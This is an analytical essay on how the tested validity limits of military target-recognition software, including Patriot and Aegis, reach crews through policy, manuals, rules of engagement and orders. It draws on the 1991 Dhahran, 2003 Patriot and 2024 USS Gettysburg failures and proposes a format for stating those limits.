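# Carrying the validated limits of targeting models into rules of engagement and mission orders

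## What a validity limit is and which documents could carry it

Armed forces use targeting software to find and identify things to attack. A validity limit is the edge of the conditions in which testers have shown that the software works. They have measured how often it is right and wrong inside the limit, but outside it the measurements are either missing or bad. A commander who uses the software outside the limit therefore relies on a performance figure that no longer applies. The people writing orders most need to know where the limit lies, but those who know work mostly in test organizations, and there are at least six kinds of document between the two groups.

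### What a recognizer does

A recognizer is software that identifies objects in sensor data, such as an infrared image or a radar return. It gives each object a label such as "tank" or "truck", usually with a score. Somebody sets a threshold, and every object that scores above it becomes a declared target. Lowering the threshold catches more real tanks, but it also means more tractors are wrongly labeled and declared as targets.

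In older recognizers, engineers write the rules. The Patriot air defense missile and the Aegis naval combat system, the two best-documented cases, sort aircraft and missiles by features such as speed, altitude and flight path. A learned recognizer gets its rules from training data. Developers give it many labeled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its labels match theirs. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so developers can miss a bad one. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on sand, the model may treat sand as evidence of a tank, and the developers may find this out only when they test it on grass.

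Governments keep much of the historical record classified, and the public part mainly concerns rule-based systems. Applying its lessons to learned recognizers is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one where the failure was in the paperwork.

### Why a measured error rate does not travel

Testers summarize a recognizer's mistakes as rates. One is the false declaration rate, the share of non-targets that the recognizer declares to be targets under stated conditions. People can easily leave out those conditions when they report the rate, but the rate can mislead readers without them.

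Write p(c) for the false declaration rate in condition c (open desert at noon, for example) and w(c) for the share of the test's non-targets that appeared in that condition. The headline figure in the test report is then an average:

test rate = Σ w(c) · p(c)

In the field, the conditions occur in different proportions, v(c), so the rate a unit experiences is Σ v(c) · p(c). If difficult conditions are more common in the field than they were in the test, the rate rises, even though the recognizer is the same and every measurement was correct. An analyst can correct for this by recomputing the average, provided the test report lists the rate for each condition. But if the field contains a condition that the test left out, the average can't be recomputed, because nobody has a value of p(c) for that condition.

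The recognizer may not give any warning that it is operating outside its validated conditions. It still outputs a label and a score in falling snow, and a learned recognizer can produce a high score on data quite unlike anything in its training set. Training the model on snow scenes does not make snow a validated condition, because validated conditions are those in which tests have measured performance.

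Conditions in which a recognizer is untested and conditions in which it tested poorly both lie outside the validity limit. People often confuse them, but they call for different decisions. If testers have measured a high false declaration rate in snow, a commander can use that rate to decide whether to require confirmation from a second sensor, confine the weapon to an area without civilians, or forbid its use. If nobody has tested the recognizer in snow, the commander can identify targets by other means, wait for a test, or accept a risk of unknown size. A test can remove an "untested" label, but a "poor" label stays until somebody changes the recognizer, which also puts the older measurements in doubt. If a manual only advises against use in snow, its reader cannot tell whether the recognizer performed poorly in snow or was never tested there.

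Thin testing falls between the two. If a recognizer is tested on n non-targets in some condition and mistakes none of them for a target, its true false-alarm rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n when n is large. The bound is about 3% after 100 trials without a false alarm and 26% after ten. With no trials, the rate could be anything. The calculation assumes independent trials, so 100 pictures of the same parked truck do not count as 100 trials.

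### From the test report to the firing decision

If the test report states the limit properly, the next document that could carry it is the weapon review, a state's legal examination of a new weapon. The manual follows, and crews use it with its companion publications on tactics to learn to operate the system. Targeting staff use weaponeering data, which are tables and programs, to estimate which weapon, and how many, will produce a wanted effect on a target. Planning software puts weapons, routes and targets together on a map. Rules of engagement are directives from a competent authority on when, where, against whom and how force may be used. The mission order, with its annexes, is a commander's instruction for one operation. The speeds in the table are typical orders of magnitude, and practice varies by country and weapon.

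| Document | Who issues it | Who reads it | How fast it can change | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon review | The ministry or service acquiring the weapon, through its lawyers | Acquisition officials and lawyers, seldom crews | Months to years; a modification can reopen it | Binds the acquisition; a condition reaches users only if a later document repeats it |
| Manual | The service's program office or doctrine center | Crews, maintainers, instructors | Months to years for an edition, days for an urgent safety notice | Operating limits usually bind, tactical advice usually does not |
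| Weaponeering data | A technical body that pools test results on munitions | Targeting staff | Periodic releases, months or more apart | No; it informs a choice |
| Planning software | The program office and its contractor | Mission planners | Weeks to months for code, hours for a data file | Only where the software blocks a plan or an order makes its checks compulsory |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and senior commanders; lower commanders may often tighten them | Commanders and everyone who may fire | Hours to weeks | Yes |
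| Mission order | The commander of the operation | Subordinate units | Minutes to days | Yes, for that operation |

This arrangement makes it hard for a limit to reach the person who fires. The offices at the top of the table are close to the test evidence, but little of what they write binds that person. Everything at the bottom is binding, but the staff officers who write it may have only a few hours and no test report. The limit therefore has to be copied several times, and each writer has reasons to shorten it. Staffs also use these documents side by side rather than in strict order, so a limit can be passed down by more than one route, but each office has some excuse for thinking that another has passed it on.

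### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon whose recognizer only cues objects to an operator is semi-autonomous. The 2023 directive replaced a 2012 version and grew from 15 pages to 24. It added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review process, but according to Breaking Defense (2023), it imposed no major new limitations.

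The directive's testing requirements are fairly demanding. Every system in its scope must go through realistic developmental testing and operational testing, in which typical users test the system in realistic conditions. The results must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt, and that it will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If a system includes AI, testers must confirm that the AI meets its design requirements for robustness and that developers can reprogram it rapidly on new data. After the initial operational tests, the services must keep collecting data, retest the system appropriately after any change, and watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more tests. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report of June 2026, described the directive as lacking specific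 testing protocols for AI. That is partly right. Section 3 has requirements for AI, but it doesn't specify sample sizes or conditions that a test must include.

The military services must establish training, doctrine and tactics, and review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand a system's capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Combatant commanders, who run US operations for a region or function, must use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing, training and approval, and must integrate them into mission planning "as appropriate".

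Certain autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The scope of this approval is the closest the directive comes to a binding validity limit. A variant or modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its intended operational environments, target sets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. But it is unclear whether an unchanged recognizer counts as either when a unit takes it from the desert to a snowbound forest. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against materiel targets such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

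The directive requires commanders to use the weapon consistently with its testing and the services to teach its limitations, but no paragraph requires anyone to tell a commander the conditions in which testers measured the model's performance. Nor does the directive require a limit statement, meaning a written sentence or table stating where the validity limit lies and what users should do there. There is a reasonable case for the omission, because the directive is a policy document and detail of this kind belongs in lower-level instructions or classified reports. A generous reader can also take "limitations" to include the tested conditions, but the directive does not require that reading, and two lines in a training course could satisfy its wording.

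The omission also weakens the directive's central standard, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the operating environment and how the weapon might fail. If so, a commander who does not know which environments the tests covered can hardly work out what level is appropriate.

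The directive's scope is a further problem, because it applies to weapon systems and excludes both unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. A recognizer that runs on a surveillance drone, or in the software a headquarters uses to build its target list, may therefore fall outside it, even though its output leads to a strike. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the Pentagon should extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that selects targets and directs the munitions. They want this mainly so that the United States can field such software faster and on a sound basis. The change would also help with validity limits, because the testing and training duties would apply to the recognizer wherever it ran.

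It is hard to establish from outside how well the Pentagon follows its own directive on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson refused to comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. There is some evidence on the Pentagon's broader AI guidelines. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covered an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. Officials had acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects do not always adhere closely to the guidelines, and the projects surveyed included target recognition.

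### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The yearly interval is new, but it is not quite the directive's first fixed revision cycle, as Bondar and Mande call it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required officials to reissue the text, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would expire after ten.

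The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December there was no public sign of a new text, though the department may have finished one without releasing it. Outsiders therefore don't know how a new text would treat validity limits, and the 2023 text is the latest they can read.

The memorandum asks for both reliability and robustness. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Reliability in this sense presupposes that somebody has written the conditions down. Asking for robustness could make limits less likely to be reported, because an office that believes its model is robust has less reason to tell anyone where the tests stopped. The memorandum also called for standardized testing and evaluation methods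 within 120 days, which officials would review before any publication, and for a curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. None of these provisions requires a limit statement for a particular system.

NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would write some of the directive's testing provisions into law and require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. Such reports could expose a bad limit after an incident but would not give crews the limit beforehand.

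### A British comparison

The UK Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, or JSP 936, in November 2024. This Joint Service Publication sets rules for AI across British defense, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. It therefore covers a recognizer in planning software or on an unarmed drone, which the American directive may not cover. It makes named senior officers answerable for responsible AI in each part of the ministry and puts into practice the ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. The reliability principle requires the ministry to keep reviewing and testing a system's performance, particularly when forces deploy it in new contexts. This comes closer than the American wording to making a move into new terrain a reason to retest, even if nobody has modified the weapon. The understanding principle requires the relevant people to have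 an appropriate grasp of the system and its outputs, which is about as vague as the American duty to teach "limitations". Neither principle specifies what a brigade staff should receive in writing or who should provide it.

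## Stating a limit that a crew can check

Neither the American directive nor the British publication prescribes how to word a limit, yet the wording can determine whether a crew acts on it. In February 1991 the US Army knew that its Patriot missile batteries became less accurate the longer they ran. It warned the crews about this but didn't tell them how many hours was too long.

### What went wrong at Dhahran

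On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that the US Army was using as a barracks. It killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, a Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the congressional watchdog then called the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a timing error in the battery's software.

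When a Patriot radar detects something that could be a Scud, the software predicts where the object should appear next. It then processes only the radar returns from the range gate, a window around that spot. If the object appears there, the software treats it as a confirmed Scud. If the range gate is in the wrong place, the software filters out the real missile.

The prediction depends on accurate time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form, and the computer cut it off at 24 bits. The University of Minnesota's *The Patriot Missile Failure* shows that each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds, so after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the computed time was about 0.34 seconds behind.

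The computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that this error should have been harmless on its own. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are slow by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. But when programmers modified the software to handle fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion and missed some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the result was off by the full 0.34 seconds. If Skeel is right, earlier versions of the software probably had no such limit on running time.

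GAO's table lists the shift in the range gate as 7 meters after one hour, 55 after eight, 137 after 20 and 687 after 100. These distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 meters per second. GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as Mach 5, or 3,750 miles per hour, which is about 1,676 meters per second and would make the final shift about 575 meters. With either speed, the Scud was far outside the range gate.

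### A warning without a number

The Army had two weeks' notice. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. (Israeli commanders used data recorders, which their American counterparts had decided against.) Project officials told GAO that a Patriot can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, the calculation is short:

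20% ÷ 8 hours = 2.5% per hour

50% ÷ 2.5% per hour = 20 hours

According to GAO, nobody at the Army did this calculation at the time. Officials corrected the software instead and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the office sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and offset the target, and that a software change was coming. The office didn't specify what run time counted as "very long". The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

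By then Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* puts the impact at 8:32 p.m., so the battery's last restart came no later than the afternoon of 21 February, the day of the message. If that message had included a number, the crew would have had roughly four days to act on it.

Officials left the number out because they presumed that nobody ran a Patriot long enough to lose a target. That would have been reasonable in Europe, where the designers expected the Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles at up to about Mach 2, and to move after a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the batteries mostly stayed in permanent positions and faced missiles more than twice as fast. The crews knew how long their systems had been running, but they didn't know that it mattered so much.

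### The order that the data allowed

The Israeli figures were enough for an order like this one:

> All Patriot batteries running software older than the 16 February release must restart the system at least once every eight hours. A restart takes 60 to 90 seconds. After eight hours without a restart, the radar is less likely to track a Scud, and after about 20 hours it will fail to track one. Where two batteries cover the same area, they must restart one at a time. This order ends for each battery when it is running the new software.

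Twenty hours would be a poor maximum because it is the point of failure, and that figure is extrapolated. The shift also grows with the target's speed, so a missile 25% faster than those in the Israeli data would be lost after 16 hours. A Florida State University calculation, which uses the slower Scud speed and takes 137 meters as the point of failure, puts failure at 24 hours. An eight-hour maximum leaves room for these differences and needs no extrapolation, which matters because GAO's account does not make clear when officials first knew the 50% figure.

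The order would have required each battery to restart three times a day, which would have taken less than five minutes in total. If a Scud arrived at a random moment, the chance that the battery would be restarting was at most 1 in 320 (90 seconds in eight hours). But switching a battery off does carry a risk. On 16 February a Scud came down in the harbor at Al Jubayl, about 500 feet from ammunition stored on a pier, while the Patriot battery there was undergoing maintenance. On the night of the Dhahran attack, the only other battery in range was out of action, so the crews couldn't have taken turns restarting. Even so, a 90-second gap would have been a far smaller risk than running for 100 hours without a restart.

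The order would have given Alpha Battery a chance to engage the Scud, but it might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentioned serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, and this Scud broke up as it reentered the atmosphere.

### The parts of a usable limit statement

Civil aviation regulators have written very similar orders for airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published one in the Federal Register (2015) after Boeing's laboratory tests found that a software counter in the 787's generator controls would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129* (2017) for a comparable problem in the Airbus A350, whose avionics systems could lose communication with one another after 149 hours. It revised the order in *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018).

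Comparing these directives with the Patriot message suggests six parts that a limit statement needs.

| Part | Patriot message, 1991 | Boeing 787 directive, 2015 | Airbus A350 directives, 2017 and 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable condition | "Very long run times" | Days of continuous power | Hours of continuous power |
| Threshold | None | 120 days; the fault appears at 248 | 149 hours; the fault may appear after 149 |
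| Consequence | The range gate shifts and the target is off-center | Loss of all AC power, possibly loss of control | Partial or total loss of some avionics functions |
| Action | None | Shut the power down, following steps in a named Boeing message | Switch the power off and on again on the ground, following Airbus's instructions |
| Version | No version named | All 787s | At first every A350-941; later only those without two named modifications |
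| Expiry | No end stated; new software on its way | Interim, pending a software upgrade | None at first; later, installation of named software |

The condition has to be something a crew can observe, even when something else causes the problem. A Patriot crew had no practical way to measure the shift in its range gate, but it could track running time with a watch and a logbook. Engineers have to convert the limit into terms the crew can observe, in this case from range-gate shift to running time, before they write to the crew.

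The threshold should include a margin. The FAA set its interval at less than half the time to failure. EASA set its interval at 149 hours, the point after which the fault may appear, though Airbus may have built a margin into that number. A wide margin is easy to justify when the action is cheap, as it was for the FAA, which estimated that a shutdown would take one hour's work, or $85 per airplane. The right margin for a weapon under attack may be narrower. Its crew also needs to know the consequence of passing the threshold, because a crew that has only heard of a target being "offset" can't judge whether a restart is worth a minute and a half without protection.

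The Patriot system shows why a stated limit should include the software version. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, and at least one modification created or worsened the fault that a later one corrected. The A350 revision handles this well by listing the software standards that fix the fault, so an operator can look up which airplanes the limit still covers.

The last part, an expiry date, is more of a proposal than an established practice. The aviation limits end when the fault is repaired, rather than on a set date. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the 787 shutdowns with a requirement to install new software. A known fault in a counter stays the same until somebody fixes it, but a recognizer's error rates can go out of date while its software stays the same, because the enemy buys different vehicles or covers the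 old ones with netting. The date is there so that somebody checks the figures again. The statement must also specify what happens on that date, since crews could run their systems for longer when the Patriot order expired but should rely on a recognizer less when its test results expire.

### An invented recognizer

Stating a statistical limit so that a crew can check it takes more work than stating a running time. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a drone's infrared camera feeds images to a learned recognizer, which declares armored vehicles to be targets. Testers tried the recognizer on armored vehicles and trucks by day and by night, but never in snow.

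| Condition | Armored vehicles declared | Rate (95% interval) | Trucks wrongly declared | False declaration rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 380 of 400 | 95% (92.4 to 96.9%) | 12 of 600 | 2% (1.0 to 3.5%) |
| Night | 90 of 100 | 90% (82.4 to 95.1%) | 9 of 100 | 9% (4.2 to 16.4%) |
| Snow | No trials | Unknown | No trials | Unknown |

The intervals are exact binomial ones, also called Clopper–Pearson intervals. For trucks at night, the upper end is the rate p at which nine or fewer mistakes in 100 trials would happen only 2.5% of the time:

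Σ (k = 0 to 9) C(100, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.164

The lower end, about 0.042, is the error rate at which nine or more mistakes would happen 2.5% of the time. Like the zero-error rule in the previous section, this calculation assumes independent trials.

The day and night intervals for trucks don't overlap, so the recognizer is very probably worse at night. The measured rates differ by a factor of 4.5, but the true difference is harder to establish because the night rate comes from only 100 trucks. With 600 trucks and the same 9% rate, the night interval would have narrowed to about 7 to 12%.

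A summary could hide the difference between day and night. Pooling the trucks gives 21 mistakes in 700, or 3%, because six out of seven trucks appeared by day. A unit that relied on this figure but worked only at night would see mistakes on about 9% of trucks.

Project Maven's record suggests that the missing figures for snow could be bad. Maven is a Pentagon program that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone footage, much of it from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the program, told The Wire China in 2026 that its algorithms couldn't recognize objects in the snow in Ukraine. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30% and recovered only after contractors retrained the algorithms on new images. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, relayed similar figures from Bloomberg. Soldiers correctly identified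 tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Those figures are old and concern other software, so they don't belong in the empty row. They also mostly describe tanks that Maven missed and don't show how many trucks it misidentified as tanks.

A limit statement for the invented recognizer could fit on a card:

> **Armored-vehicle recognizer, software version 2.1 only.** These limits expire on 30 June 2027.  
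> **Sunrise to sunset, no snow.** Expect it to declare about 95 of every 100 armored vehicles and, wrongly, about 2 of every 100 trucks (possibly as many as 4). Check the image yourself before accepting a declaration.  
> **Sunset to sunrise, no snow.** Expect it to declare about 90 of every 100 armored vehicles and, wrongly, about 9 of every 100 trucks (possibly as many as 16). Confirm every declaration with a second sensor.  
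> **Any snow, falling or on the ground in view, day or night.** The recognizer is untested in snow, and its error rates are unknown. Do not rely on its declarations; identify targets by other means.  
> **All conditions.** Trucks were the only non-targets tested. The recognizer does not distinguish friendly armor from enemy armor. After the expiry date, or with any other software version, treat every condition as untested.

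The figures in brackets are the upper ends of the intervals, rounded to whole trucks, because a crew can plan for a bad result but can't do much with an interval. The threshold for snow is "any" because there are no measurements to support a higher one. The actions are only examples, since testers have no authority to choose them and a commander could reasonably forbid use at night altogether. A real card would also need to cover terrain, range and camera angle.

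If developers retrain the recognizer on snow scenes, the crew needs a new card, with the day and night rates measured again. Writing the limit down also creates a security risk, because an enemy who captured the card could wait for snow. That risk is a good reason to control who holds copies, but hardly a reason to keep the card from the crew.

### What a crew can and cannot observe

A crew can check every condition on the card during a mission. It can compare the time with sunrise and sunset, see snow in the image, and read the software version on a screen if the developers display it there. It can usually read the range and the camera angle as well.

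Viewing angle can greatly affect a recognizer's accuracy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental recognizer that worked well in the conditions it was built for but failed in new ones. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reported that developers had trained it to find a single surface-to-air missile from an oblique angle, and that the Air Force then asked it to find several from almost directly overhead. It was right 25% of the time. A limit on viewing angle, stated in degrees, would have been easy to write and check.

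A crew can check the recognizer's confidence score, but an instruction such as "do not use when confidence is low" would have let nearly all of these mistakes through. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, in *Defense One*, cites Simpson as saying that the algorithm was 90% confident in its answers.

A crew cannot see some other conditions. The tests of the invented recognizer measured mistakes on trucks, so its false declaration rate for buses or tractors is unknown. A warning about buses would help only a crew that had already identified the vehicle as a bus, and that crew wouldn't need the recognizer. Camouflage and decoys are even harder to spot because the enemy designs them to escape notice. Even the state of the sensor can be hard to judge from a distance. Manson described uncrewed boats with a single camera, on which one drop of sea spray can interfere with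 tracking.

Software could check some conditions for the crew. The Patriot's clock reset to zero at every restart, so the computer already held the running time, and a simple alarm at eight hours would have made the limit hard to miss. A timer can't detect that the enemy has started covering its tanks with a new type of netting. Intelligence staff may learn of the change first, and they would have to give the crew a condition it can check, such as a date after which the card no longer applies in a particular area.

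## How known weaknesses failed to reach crews in 2003 and 2024

In 1991 Patriot crews at least received a warning, although it gave no specific number. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after the software classified them as missiles. Army tests had already revealed this weakness, but the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. In December 2024 the crew of an American cruiser shot down a Navy jet while the ship's identification equipment was malfunctioning. The sailors on watch that night did not know the equipment was unreliable, although some others on the ship did.

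### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when a US Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly toward them. They queried the object electronically, received no reply and fired in self-defense.

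The query came from a system called identification friend or foe, or IFF. An air defense battery sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder may be broken or the battery may lack the right codes.

On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. In a third incident, the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the battery's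 crew had taken cover and left it running automatically, and its radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy.

Much of what the public knows about the Tornado accident comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British Board of Inquiry. The board listed eight contributory factors, beginning with the criteria the Patriot computer used to recognize anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base without an IFF reply met them. Broad criteria, like a low threshold, produce more false declarations. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

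The crew had complied with their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defense. They thought they faced one mainly because of the software's classification and the missing reply. The board concluded that the rules were "not robust enough" to protect a friendly aircraft in that position.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. They lacked a wider picture of the airspace and the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Their equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working, but the Tornado didn't respond. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew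 had checked the transponder before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission.

### Where the test findings stopped

After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked the Army Research Laboratory how Patriot units had come to make such mistakes. A team there read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. One of its members, Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reported that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. (MANPRINT was the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

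Developers' technical upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not enter operator training, tactics or units' standing procedures. Those responsible for Patriot assumed that operators could compensate for wrong classifications, but nobody tested whether they could.

The operators had little preparation for catching the software's mistakes. Their training consisted largely of drills, and Hawley described a culture in Patriot units that emphasized "trusting the system without question". The British board likewise said that Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

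It is less clear whether anyone had told the users about the problems. Hawley wrote that the users either did not hear of them or, if they did, took little effective action. A better-written warning can help users who never heard of a problem, but it may not help those who knew and carried on.

Some of the Army's air defense users probably knew about the problem. Hawley also wrote that after the 1991 Gulf War these users, including those who developed the Army's air defense training, acquiesced in the developers' lack of urgency about classification accuracy, which they could hardly have done without knowing about it. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds had given them confidence in the system.

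Around 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that was meant to correct the problems behind the 2003 shootdowns. The risk was known by then, but crews in the test still engaged friendly aircraft far too often. The request to release the software mostly left out the problems with operators and training. The Army's evaluator could inform the training commands but had no authority to make them act.

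The finding thus reached the testers and developers but not the crews. Hawley gives no misclassification rates or test conditions, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the tests resembled the two shootdowns. The account is credible partly because it reflects badly on its source, since Hawley concluded that the Army's own human-performance specialists had missed the largest problems for 20 years.

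### Thousands of friendly aircraft for each missile

A second known weakness made misclassification more dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in the war. Many training exercises had already shown the same thing, and the board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. An Army briefing, which Government Executive described in July 2003, attributed the problem partly to transponders that had been overloaded with queries in earlier tests and exercises. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, told the magazine that joint tests had found related communications problems as far back as the early 1990s.

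With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a low rate of such failures mattered. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. If, for illustration, one friendly aircraft in 100 had failed to answer a query, there would have been about 45 unanswered queries to friendly flights for every enemy missile. The ratio would have varied between batteries, since many flights never passed near a Patriot, but a failure to answer was clearly poor evidence of an enemy on its own. The software had to tell aircraft from missiles mainly by how they flew, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for that.

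Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, yet they made up 18% of all US Patriot engagements. Testers could not have measured a rate that low, because by the zero-error rule they would have needed more than 60,000 flights without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was lower.

But the operational tests did reveal misclassifications, presumably in far fewer flights. One explanation is that a misclassification does not always lead to a shot. Another is that the software made mistakes much more often in some conditions than in the war as a whole. Flying without a working transponder is probably one such condition, since the British board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado from being classified as a missile. Testers could have measured the error rate for such flights separately, and a crew could have used the result.

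The Defense Science Board also thought Patriot's operating method was a poor match for the war. The protocol was largely automatic, as it would need to be under heavy missile attack. In Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, and a battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own battalion. The automatic protocol was in effect suited only to heavy attack, but nobody seems to have told crews to operate differently when attacks were light. According to the Army briefing, crews' skills at following aircraft had also declined over 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

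### USS Gettysburg in December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which uses the Aegis combat system, directed air defense for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 December 2024, the carrier's jets attacked the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. As the American jets returned, the crew mistook two F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired on both. One was serving as a tanker, and its two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. The other missile missed the second jet by about 100 feet.

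The Navy released its investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* includes passages in which several watchstanders, the sailors who operate the ship's sensors and weapons, described frequent IFF failures. The display sometimes showed old replies and sometimes omitted replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted form. Nobody properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

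According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had changed while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators did not know that IFF was failing. They saw the jets as unknown contacts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF was working. The crew also wrongly believed that Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was working, although it had been down for about three hours that evening.

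Several other things had gone wrong by then. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists a helicopter landing that reduced the ship's radar coverage and a radar fault on the early-warning aircraft overhead. Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the strike and did not understand when the jets would return. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Some people aboard believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

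A Navy official told reporters, including The War Zone, that the software problem related to the IFF trouble was "across the board", and the Navy has since paid for repairs to the fleet's Aegis software. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, claimed in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the software reached the ship with faults that delayed IFF messages, and that the Navy never told the crew about them. His article appeared before the investigation and relied on unnamed sources. The official's account makes the faults plausible but does not establish that anyone ashore knew of them before the shootdown.

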